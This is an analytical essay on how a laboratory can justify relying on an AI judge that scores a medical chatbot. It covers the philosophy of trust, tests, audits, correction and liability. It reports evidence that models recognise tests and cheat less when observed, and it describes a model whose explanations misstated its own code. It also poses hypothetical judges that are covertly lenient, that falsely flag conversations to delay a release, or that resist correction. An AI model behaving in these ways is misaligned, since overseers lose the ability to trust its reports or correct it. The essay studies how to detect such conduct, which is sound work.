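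The defender's strongest remaining argument concerns situations where none of the three policies works, because the values are too hard to state, the cases are too many to refer, and nobody has time to read the rules. The laboratory would then be accepting someone else's sense of what matters. If that someone were a doctor, it would have some idea of where that sense came from, since she has been ill herself and has seen patients get worse. That is a reason to expect her to do better than the judge on a kind of case new to both. It is still a prediction, and the laboratory could test it by collecting such cases, waiting to see which patients came to harm, and counting how many of those patients the doctor and the judge had each flagged.

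## Checking that the judge behaves the same when it is not being tested

A laboratory can test its judge by planting a bad rule in the rubric or slipping in conversations its doctors have already disagreed about. These tests are useful only if the judge works the same way whether or not it is being tested. People make a similar assumption about their colleagues, whom they expect to be as honest and careful alone as in company. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1980s about what justifies this assumption about colleagues.

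### Sanctions or character

In 1987 the philosopher Michel Blais argued that self-interest is enough to keep researchers honest, so they don't have to be morally good. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, explain that he treated a researcher's choice to report truthfully as a move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both are honest. When the same players keep meeting, they can keep each other honest by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Researchers who report truthfully get truthful reports back, and those who don't lose their colleagues' help.

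Hardwig replied in 1991 that scientific institutions often have no sanctions for fraud, or only ineffective ones. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, quotes his conclusion that there are no "people-proof" institutions. Reforms can reduce scientists' dependence on one another's character but can't remove it.

Whether self-interest keeps researchers honest depends partly on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose a researcher gains 2 units of whatever she values by inventing a result, and loses 10 if she is caught. On average, she benefits from inventing results whenever her chance of being caught is below one in five. Frost-Arnold, in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* (2013), objects to explaining cooperation by self-interest alone. According to Rolin, she thinks this explanation wrongly assumes that communities always detect and punish cheating. Peer reviewers ask whether a paper is original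 and well argued, but they don't audit every stage of the research. Some requests for data happen only once, and a graduate student can rarely retaliate against a professor. Closer monitoring may even backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations.

Machery quotes a senior scientist who discovered that a junior colleague had been making up his data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting early results. Machery advises relying on colleagues only when there is real evidence of their ability and effort, whether the effort comes from goodwill, self-interest or habit. This is a reasonable compromise between Blais and Hardwig, but such evidence can be hard to recognise, since the junior colleague's early results probably looked like real evidence too.

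### What a judge has in place of these

The company that sells a judge-agent has much the same incentives as Blais's researchers, because customers who caught its product cheating might leave. The judge itself fits his model poorly. Unless someone gives it a record of earlier work, it may not remember previous batches, in which case it isn't playing a repeated game. It may also have no preference between staying in use and being replaced.

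Developers can still retrain the judge. Retraining changes its behaviour directly, whether or not the judge cares about being retrained, whereas a fine only gives a dishonest scientist a reason to behave better. But developers can only correct the faults they detect, so Frost-Arnold's point about detection applies here too.

For an AI judge, the counterpart of character is a stable disposition to apply the rubric carefully and report truthfully, no matter who is watching. The functional argument requires this disposition because it requires a judge to be predictable, and a judge that is careful only during tests does not behave predictably outside them.

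Thin accounts of trust are weakest on the question of whether a judge behaves the same when it is not being tested. A rope can't detect that it is being tested, so its behavior in a test is good evidence of how it will behave in a climb. A system that can model its evaluators might do well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. Even a hundred good results would then be little evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. On a thin account, people who rely on such a judge without questioning it still trust it, but it is harder to justify their trust by the judge's record than it would be to justify trust in a rope by the rope's record.

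### Evidence that models recognise tests

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This affected an outside check of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour (Anthropic system card, February 2026). Apollo found nothing egregious in its preliminary tests. But because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. The model's good behaviour in those tests was therefore weak evidence that it was safe, though Apollo did not find that it was unsafe.

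Counting such remarks misses any awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. By April, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it was also trying to measure unspoken awareness and suppress the internal representations behind it. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized". That model scored the sessions in the September audit. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being in a test significantly more than earlier models had.

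The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has the highest figure so far for how often a model's choices were influenced by treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals during each audit session, and a judge then scored the session from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of sessions scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

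cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, or it might take more liberties because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

One small experiment suggests that the newest model cheats less when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that offered a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little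 difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task with one added line, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing. It also concerns a model doing a task rather than judging one. Still, anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in place would have underestimated its cheating on this task nearly fivefold.

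Fable 5.2's descriptions of its own work also almost misled the tester, peralice. When automated graders marked some runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the numbers the model said its solutions used were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

A laboratory can accept a judge that recognises every test, provided its verdicts are the same when it is not being tested. A hospital technician knows when inspectors are visiting, and the hospital only needs her to work equally well when they aren't. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude allows the model to say it suspects a test, but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real. cheema calls this consistency *evaluation invariance*, and a judge must have it to be predictable.

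### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its judge is *unsound*, meaning that it would give misleading verdicts in ordinary work. A sound judge always passes the laboratory's test, and an unsound one passes with probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a judge is unsound after it has passed is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

A pass lowers the chance that the judge is unsound from 10% to 2.2% if an unsound judge can't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time. The chance falls only to 9.5% if an unsound judge always recognises the test and then passes 95% of the time.

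| How often an unsound judge recognises the test | How often it passes | Chance that a judge is unsound after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.2% |
| Half the time | 57.5% | 6.0% |
| Always | 95% | 9.5% |

If an unsound judge recognises even occasional tests, a pass is much weaker evidence that a judge is sound. A pass brings the chance that the judge is unsound below 3% only if an unsound judge would recognise no more than about one test in ten.

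More tests of the same type would not help much. If an unsound judge recognises them all, five passes in a row still leave a 7.9% chance that the judge is unsound. That figure assumes the results are independent, which they probably aren't, since whatever gives away one test is likely to give away the next. Recognition also makes failures rarer, but any failure is still conclusive in this example because a sound judge never fails.

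Nobody can work out *q* from the published figures. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of sessions in which awareness influenced some choice, not the share in which it turned a failure into a pass. This is why cheema's complaint matters to anyone who wants to use the results. The laboratory needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, as well as how often it suspects one.

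### Checking work that the judge has already done

Unlike people who test a model before its release, the laboratory can examine the judge's ordinary work. Suppose doctors choose 300 verdicts at random a week after the judge delivered them. The judge couldn't have known which ones they would pick, so it couldn't have taken more care with those 300. For everyday verdicts, this largely removes the worry that the judge behaves differently when it recognizes a test, provided that the audits continue. If the laboratory stopped them and the judge could tell, its earlier record would be weaker evidence of how it behaves now.

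Random audits are much less useful for finding faults that appear only in rare situations. A judge might generally assess medical advice fairly but be lenient when an unfavourable verdict would block the release of a model from its own family. That situation might arise twice a year, and a random sample would probably miss both cases.

The laboratory can look for such faults by changing what it tells the judge about its situation. It could give the judge the same 500 conversations twice, once with a note that this is a test and once with a note that staff will act on the verdicts without checking them. Some verdicts may change even between identical runs, so the laboratory should also run one version twice. If 12 verdicts change between identical runs and 14 change between the two versions, the note made little difference. If 60 change between the versions, and most go from harmful to harmless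 when the note says staff won't check, the laboratory should stop accepting verdicts unread. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the judge may have treated both versions as tests.

Realistic materials reduce that risk. Conversations from actual patients are probably harder to recognise as tests than scenarios written for testing, like most of those in Anthropic's September audit. Developers with access to the judge's internals can also try suppressing its representation of being in a test. If its verdicts stay the same, that is some evidence that they don't depend on the representation, though the developers may have found only part of it. If the verdicts change, the reason may be that the intervention damaged something else.

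Carelessness is usually easier to find than deceit because it leaves traces in the records. The laboratory can log whether the judge opened the whole transcript before giving its verdict, and whether the passages it quotes appear there. These logs also help detect deceit. peralice found out what Fable 5.2 had done by comparing its explanation with its code, and a judge's account of its work needs to be compared with the logs in the same way.

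### Whether honesty has to come from moral motives

A follower of Hardwig could say that no set of checks replaces character. A technician who reports a spoiled sample because she thinks deceit is wrong has the same reason to report it when nobody is watching, but she would have no such reason if she were only afraid of getting caught.

Some moral motives make people predictable, but others don't. Suppose the judge cares deeply about patients and believes that the laboratory is about to release the chatbot too soon. It might falsely flag hundreds of harmless conversations, out of kindness, to delay the release. The laboratory needs something narrower than concern for patients, namely an unwillingness to give false verdicts even for a good cause.

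Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about AI motivation shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. An agent that wants to minimize the total number of lies may tell one now to prevent five later, while an agent that refuses to lie considers only whether what it is about to say is a lie. Carlsmith thinks the safety of advanced AI depends mainly on motives like this refusal, which rule out certain actions and leave the agent to choose among the rest on other grounds.

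He also argues that these motives needn't be human ones. One AI might be motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the cases it actually meets. Two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would count as a lie and both be honest in everyday life. Similarly, image classifiers can recognise cats reliably enough in new photographs, even though tricks like the toaster patch show that they don't process images quite as people do.

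Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat with producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough for most photographs, but a search for the most catlike image is likely to find the places where the concept is wrong. Similarly, a judge whose idea of harm is a little strange may be good enough to sort conversations for an audit, but may not be good enough to train another model. If the laboratory trains a chatbot to score as highly as possible with that judge, the chatbot may learn to exploit the cases the judge gets wrong.

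The schmonesty example doesn't cover the hardest case, because Carlsmith stipulates that the second AI isn't faking good behaviour to mislead its developers, which a judge could do but a rope couldn't. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats that possibility separately. Carlsmith thinks that studying an AI's behaviour can be extremely powerful if people can rule out scheming, but that evaluations have to meet a higher standard if they can't. He also accepts that unfamiliar motives make behaviour harder to predict. People have some idea of how an honest colleague will act in a new situation because they understand honesty from their own lives, but they have no such experience of schmonesty.

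Any stable disposition would therefore be enough to guard against deceit, as long as it held outside tests. A recognisably moral motive would let people predict more of the judge's behaviour, but the laboratory would still need to audit the judge's ordinary work to find out whether it had such a motive.

### Whether the judge needs something to lose

Another view is that people are honest partly because of what they could lose by cheating. People who cheat may feel guilty, and they risk their reputation and their place in the group. In experiments Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, participants paid to punish free riders even though they gained nothing by it, and cooperation broke down when they couldn't punish them. An AI has no place in the group to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feels no guilt. On this view, sanctions can't work on it, and people can't yet trust it as they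 trust one another.

This may explain trust between people well, but it doesn't show that a judge needs a stake of its own. A thermometer has no stake, so it gains nothing by hiding a fault, which is one reason to believe its readings. Giving a judge a stake could also make tests less informative. An unsound judge that wanted to avoid replacement would have a reason to look out for tests and pass them, which would move the laboratory from the top row of the table towards the bottom.

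Someone who holds this view can reply that people not only want to survive but also depend on one another, so they lose something when others come to harm. A judge that wanted to survive and also depended on people might be safer than one that only wanted to survive. But nobody knows how to create that dependence in an AI, or how to confirm that it had the intended effect, and a failed attempt could leave a judge that cared about its own survival and not about people. The laboratory would do better with a judge that had nothing to gain from deceiving it.

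### Good motives without responsibility

Even if the follower of Hardwig is right that only a moral motive could justify confidence in what the judge does unobserved, the judge wouldn't have to be morally responsible, because someone can have moral motives without being morally responsible. A kind eight-year-old may refuse to lie because she thinks lying hurts people, and she may be more truthful than many adults. But if she passed on a wrong message about a prescription, nobody would blame her as they would blame a nurse. The reverse is also possible, since a swindler is fully responsible for his lies and has no good motives for telling them. A judge might have a steady aversion to false verdicts and still lack whatever makes blame appropriate, which on Giere's view includes consciousness.

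Koskinen's premise that only responsible agents are proper objects of trust therefore requires more than the danger of deceit justifies. Hardwig's argument supports requiring good character, and even Jones's condition, that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act, concerns motivation rather than blame. Being open to blame makes someone more honest in private only if the prospect of blame affects what she does. It then works like one of Blais's sanctions, and its effect is limited by other people's ability to find out what she did.

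## Correcting a wrong verdict and saying who answers for it

Suppose a hospital technician swaps two blood samples and a patient gets the wrong treatment. The prospect of blame helps to fix the error by giving the technician a reason to report the swap and label samples more carefully afterwards. Blame also settles who owes the patient an explanation, an apology and perhaps money. The same person can usually correct the error and answer for it, so people seldom think of these as separate jobs.

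When a machine makes an error, correcting it and answering for it are easily separated. If a label printer has been putting the wrong names on samples, the hospital can replace it the same day and never tell the patients, or compensate every patient and leave the printer running. The functional argument requires *corrigibility*, which means that people can find and correct a judge's errors without resistance from it. This covers only the repair, so a perfectly corrigible judge could still leave an injured patient with nobody to complain to.

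The judge can't do much about that itself. It can write an apology and an explanation, though the explanation may not match how it reached the verdict. It has no money to pay her and no licence to lose. Moral agency would solve only part of the problem. A patient injured by a careless nurse can blame the nurse, but normally seeks compensation from the hospital, which employs the nurse and has the money. If the judge were a moral agent, it could perhaps apologise and mean it, which some patients would value, but they would still need the laboratory for everything else.

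### What it takes to correct a judge

To work out what went wrong with a verdict, the laboratory needs the transcript, the judge's stated reasons, the version of the model, and the rubric the judge was using at the time. If the judge had added only 22 of its 40 rules when it judged a conversation, the laboratory should rerun that conversation with those 22. If doctors later decide that the 17th rule was a mistake, the laboratory can take every conversation judged after the rule was added, rerun it without that rule, and see which verdicts change. Searching only for verdicts that cite the rule could miss affected verdicts, because the judge may have applied the rule without saying so.

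People also need a way to dispute a verdict. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI that screens for misinformation, concludes that people have to keep challenging an algorithm's decisions in public because computer scientists can test only a very small sample of them. The same applies to the laboratory, since a patient may know something no doctor could learn from the transcript, such as that the clinic the chatbot recommended has closed.

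But appeals are more likely to reveal a judge's false alarms than its misses. The chatbot's engineers see every flag and have a reason to dispute the wrong ones, whereas patients don't know that a judge has read their conversations, let alone cleared them. In the earlier example, the judge raised 490 false alarms and missed 20 harmful conversations. Suppose the engineers successfully appeal 200 of the false alarms and patients complain about two of the misses. If the laboratory corrects the judge using only these appeals, it gives the judge 100 examples of being too strict for every one of being too lenient, and the judge will probably miss more harm than before. The laboratory can reduce the imbalance by asking patients what happened after they used the chatbot and checking the judge's verdict whenever one of them reports harm.

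Once the laboratory has found an error, the simplest correction is to edit the rubric, though it can also ask the supplier to retrain the judge. Developers would like to correct a model more directly by finding where it stores a mistaken idea and changing it there, but knowing where a model stores something is a poor guide to changing it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard technique to locate the layers in which a language model seemed to hold simple facts, then edited the facts at various layers. How strongly a layer seemed to hold a fact barely predicted whether an edit there would work. Their model was small by today's standards and editing methods may have improved, but a judge's idea of harm is presumably harder to locate than a single fact.

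Whichever method the laboratory uses, it has to check the result. Suppose doctors find 40 conversations in which the judge wrongly cleared a referral to a closed clinic. They can write a new rule while looking at 20 of these and test it on the other 20, along with 400 conversations that the judge had correctly cleared. If the judge now flags 19 of the 20 but also 30 of the 400, the rule seems to catch the original error but creates a new problem. At that rate, the judge would raise about 700 extra false alarms across the 9,310 harmless conversations it used to clear, which is more than all the flags it raised before. The laboratory should repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model. It should also review ordinary verdicts, because a judge that detects the test could pass without any change in how it handles ordinary conversations.

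A judge's resistance to correction is easy to overlook if the judge is polite. To test for this, the laboratory can delete a rule the judge wrote and see whether the judge adds it back in other words or keeps giving verdicts as if the rule were still there.

The conscientious technician also reports errors that nobody else has noticed, and none of this replaces that. The laboratory could ask its judge to reread old verdicts and list any it would now change. To test how far it can rely on that list, the laboratory could add 50 verdicts that doctors know are wrong to the judge's records and count how many the judge reports. If the judge reports 45, it is doing much of what conscience does for the technician, at least for errors that doctors can recognise. With this addition, corrigibility seems to cover the first job of blame reasonably well.

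### Depending on the people who made the instrument

Whoever made the AI judge is a natural candidate to answer for a wrong verdict. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that relying on an instrument differs from taking someone's word but can still involve depending on other people. Instruments belong to social practices that entitle users to expect certain things of designers and manufacturers.

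Goldberg illustrates this with an old philosophical example in which someone reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Philosophers usually say her belief is true and justified but too lucky to be knowledge. Goldberg thinks whether it is justified depends on local practice. If people are entitled to expect that someone winds and checks the clocks, that expectation has not been met, and her belief may not be justified. The clock's failure is then also a failure by the person who should have wound it.

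For a judge-agent, this suggests asking who failed to meet which expectation. The laboratory can reasonably expect the supplier to have tested the judge for the purposes it advertises. Goldberg adds that users are entitled to expect notice of innovations that affect their use of an instrument, which would include an update that makes the judge more lenient. Patients can expect the laboratory to maintain the judge by reading the rules it adds.

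People have had little time to settle these expectations, so suppliers and laboratories may disagree about who should check a rule that the judge wrote for itself. *Responsible AI for Research*, by Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, describes a proposal by Federica Russo and colleagues that people who can't verify a system's reliability can instead ask whether its makers designed it with care and have incentives to make it reliable. The laboratory would want to know, for instance, whether its supplier loses customers when the judge is strict.

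An AI judge that argues for its verdicts is also not much like an instrument such as a clock. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that the beliefs people get from such systems resemble neither beliefs based on instruments nor beliefs based on testimony. Even so, the supplier and the laboratory made choices that they may or may not be able to defend. Koskinen would accept this, but she and Peters disagree about whether the makers of an opaque system can also vouch for its results.

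### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

Sometimes the makers may have met every reasonable expectation. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) define a *strange error* by two features. It results from something in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Their example, from Paul Humphreys, is a man called Roger who almost always labels pictures of cubes correctly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. People who had trusted Roger about cubes would start to wonder whether he knew what a cube was.

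An error rate doesn't show how much damage each mistake does. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgments right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The AI makes a fifth as many mistakes, but if each did more than five times as much damage, its patients would be worse off overall.

Their argument about blame starts from the premise that people are culpable for a result only if they were aware of the probable consequences of their actions and the moral significance of those consequences. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who neglected to find out, but the engineers couldn't have found out what strange errors their system would make, because there is not yet a general theory of why these errors occur. So a strange error can injure a patient without anyone being at fault for failing to predict it.

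Rathkopf and Heinrichs then qualify this considerably. Many errors are ordinary, and developers who don't test for them are to blame. Developers also know by now that strange errors happen, even if they can't predict any particular one, so they should allow for them and tell patients. They would be to blame for hiding the risk. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think it unlikely that nobody will be to blame for a harm, but it may be hard to say who is, because many people and often several institutions contribute to one medical system. They therefore recommend looking for ways to compensate people that don't depend on finding a culprit, while still holding bad actors liable.

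This seems right, and the practical part doesn't depend on accepting their account of blame. A patient with hospital bills needs the money now, even if the supplier and the laboratory are still arguing. If the laboratory expected four serious injuries per million conversations, at an average cost of $50,000, it could pay for them by setting aside 20 cents a conversation. Its contribution should rise if injuries do, or it would have less reason to prevent them.

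Money doesn't satisfy every victim. Some want someone punished even when nobody deserves it, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that people may have to give up some of their retributive habits. A patient may reasonably refuse until somebody has shown her that the error really was strange, because a laboratory that had skipped its tests could use the same excuse.

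### What "trustworthy" can hide

*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, which treats trust as a moral relationship, warns that designing "trustworthy" AI moves trust from people to artefacts and can obscure what the people and institutions behind them owe to others. For example, a designer who encourages users to rely too much on a system fails to treat them honestly and respectfully. The paper also cites the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who finds that opaque AI leaves gaps in patient care, including uncertainty about who is responsible and whether patients can make informed decisions. Explaining the software better is necessary but doesn't close these gaps.

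Someone at the laboratory can test for this by rewriting any sentence that calls the judge trustworthy to say who checked it and who decided to rely on it. "The judge is trustworthy" might become "Two doctors read 300 of its verdicts in March and found no mistakes, and the medical director decided to accept the rest." If nobody can say who did these things, someone has not done the work that the original sentence implied. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* also implies that the laboratory should record which patients it consulted about the rubric and how their values affected it.

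But the warning is about how people use the word "trustworthy", and a laboratory can call its AI judge trustworthy without hiding who is responsible if it names the doctors who answer for the verdicts.

### One wrong verdict

A patient tells the chatbot that her clinic has closed and her tablets will run out on Friday, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. The chatbot tells her to ask her doctor. The judge has by then written a rule that clears any reply referring the patient to a doctor, so it marks the conversation harmless, and the laboratory doesn't change the chatbot. A month later another patient asks the same question, gets the same reply, stops taking the tablets all at once and has a seizure.

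This is an ordinary error that a doctor who read the conversation would have noticed. Yet everyone involved can truthfully say something in their own defence. The company that developed the judge tested it thoroughly on dangerous advice, and it was the laboratory that let the judge rewrite the rubric. The laboratory bought a judge with a good record and had doctors audit 300 of its verdicts. The doctor who reviewed the new rules had one afternoon to check forty of them, and this one looked sensible because she usually does want patients to see a doctor.

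Several things could prevent the right people from answering for a wrong verdict. If the judge's rules took effect without anyone adopting them, the laboratory can describe them as the judge's decision. If the reviewer had to approve the rules but had no authority to reject them, she would take the blame for a choice she did not make. The supplier might have changed the model after the audit without telling anyone, so that the doctors vouched for a different judge from the one in use. The patient might not complain, because she has never heard of the judge and thinks she misunderstood the chatbot.

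The simplest way to prevent this is for the laboratory to answer to the patient for the whole chain. It chose the judge, let the judge change the rubric and decided how many verdicts to check. If the supplier was partly at fault, the laboratory can recover some of the compensation under their contract without making the patient wait. Inside the laboratory, each rule needs a named doctor who adopted it and had the time and authority to refuse.

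### Acne prescriptions and computer science papers

Two arrangements from 2026 divide these duties quite differently. In October, Utah allowed the company Nolla Health to run a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews those for patients 101 to 500 after they go out, and then checks a weekly sample.

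The early stages are a fairly good test for common errors. If one prescription in 100 were wrong and the physician recognised every mistake, there would be about a 37% chance of finding no mistakes in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of finding none in all 500. These stages provide little evidence about an error that affects one patient in 5,000, or about patients unlike the first 500.

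The company's responsibility doesn't decrease as physicians check fewer prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. The company's terms of use may not limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement relaxes some state rules for twelve months, but patients who suffer physical harm keep their remedies under all the laws it doesn't waive. The company also may not suggest that Utah endorses its technology. The 5,000th patient can therefore hold the company liable on the same terms as the third, even though a physician will have read the third patient's prescription and probably not hers.

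The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers for the 2027 conference may use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes authors fully responsible for the contents of their papers. Reviewers are responsible for their reviews and decisions, and they may use AI to support their judgment but not to replace it.

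Authors also have to show that they understand the work. Each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem and the main ideas of the proof. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. But reviewers don't have to watch the videos. At 25 minutes each, videos for the 1,665 submissions would last nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one member watched each video. That is feasible, but having a few reviewers watch each one would take several times as long.

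STOC asks for an explanation but does not compensate anyone misled by a false theorem, while Utah protects the patient's claim to compensation without requiring anyone to explain a particular prescription. Both choices suit their purposes. A proof is only useful to other researchers if they can follow it, and they can check it without knowing whether a person or an AI thought of it. A patient with a burned face mainly needs treatment and someone to pay for it.

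The laboratory could use both approaches. A doctor who adopts one of the judge's rules could explain it to colleagues and answer their questions without the judge's help. Doing this for forty rules might take a day or two. Nobody could do it for 9,330 unflagged verdicts, so the laboratory would check a sample of them and accept liability for any errors the sample missed.

### What EU law asks of deployers

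The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, these *deployers* must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. For some systems, they must also tell people that the system is making or assisting in decisions about them.

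These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The laboratory would have these duties only if its judge counted as high-risk, which depends on what the judge is for. A judge that sorts old conversations for engineers might not count.

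The list is still a useful guide to what a responsible deployer does, but a company can follow it on paper without really overseeing the system. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy workers, warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Real evidence would include a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the events that require her to step in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could also be too short for the laboratory, because a patient may take longer than that to connect her illness with the chatbot.

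### Whether this answers Koskinen

Placing responsibility in people concedes much of Koskinen's position, since in every arrangement described here responsible agents answer for the unchecked work. None of these arrangements makes the AI judge a responsible agent, but Koskinen never required an instrument to be one.

Her remaining claim is that nobody can vouch for an opaque AI's results. A company can be liable for a tool that nobody can vouch for, so accepting liability for harm, as Nolla Health must in Utah, doesn't refute her claim. To refute it, somebody has to be able to defend the grounds for the AI's verdicts.

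Somebody can answer for part of the judge's work. The doctor who adopted a rule can defend it, and the doctors who ran the audit can defend the error rate. When a patient complains, a doctor can reread the conversation and tell her why the judge should have flagged it, but may not be able to say why the judge cleared it. That matters less to the patient than whether the judge will make the same mistake again, and the laboratory can test for that without fully explaining what went on inside the judge.

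A defender of Koskinen could reply that although the head of a hospital laboratory also vouches for results she has never seen, a technician can say how each one was produced, while the judge's verdict comes only with a written explanation that may be false. The reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on the case. For a tenfold overdose, the transcript and a reference book supply better grounds than a technician's memory would. The lack of anyone who can explain the verdict is serious when no one has read it, doctors disagree about the case, and the judge applied a standard it never wrote down. If such a verdict leads to an injury, the laboratory responsible for it can compensate the patient, but nobody there can tell her what the standard was or defend it to her.
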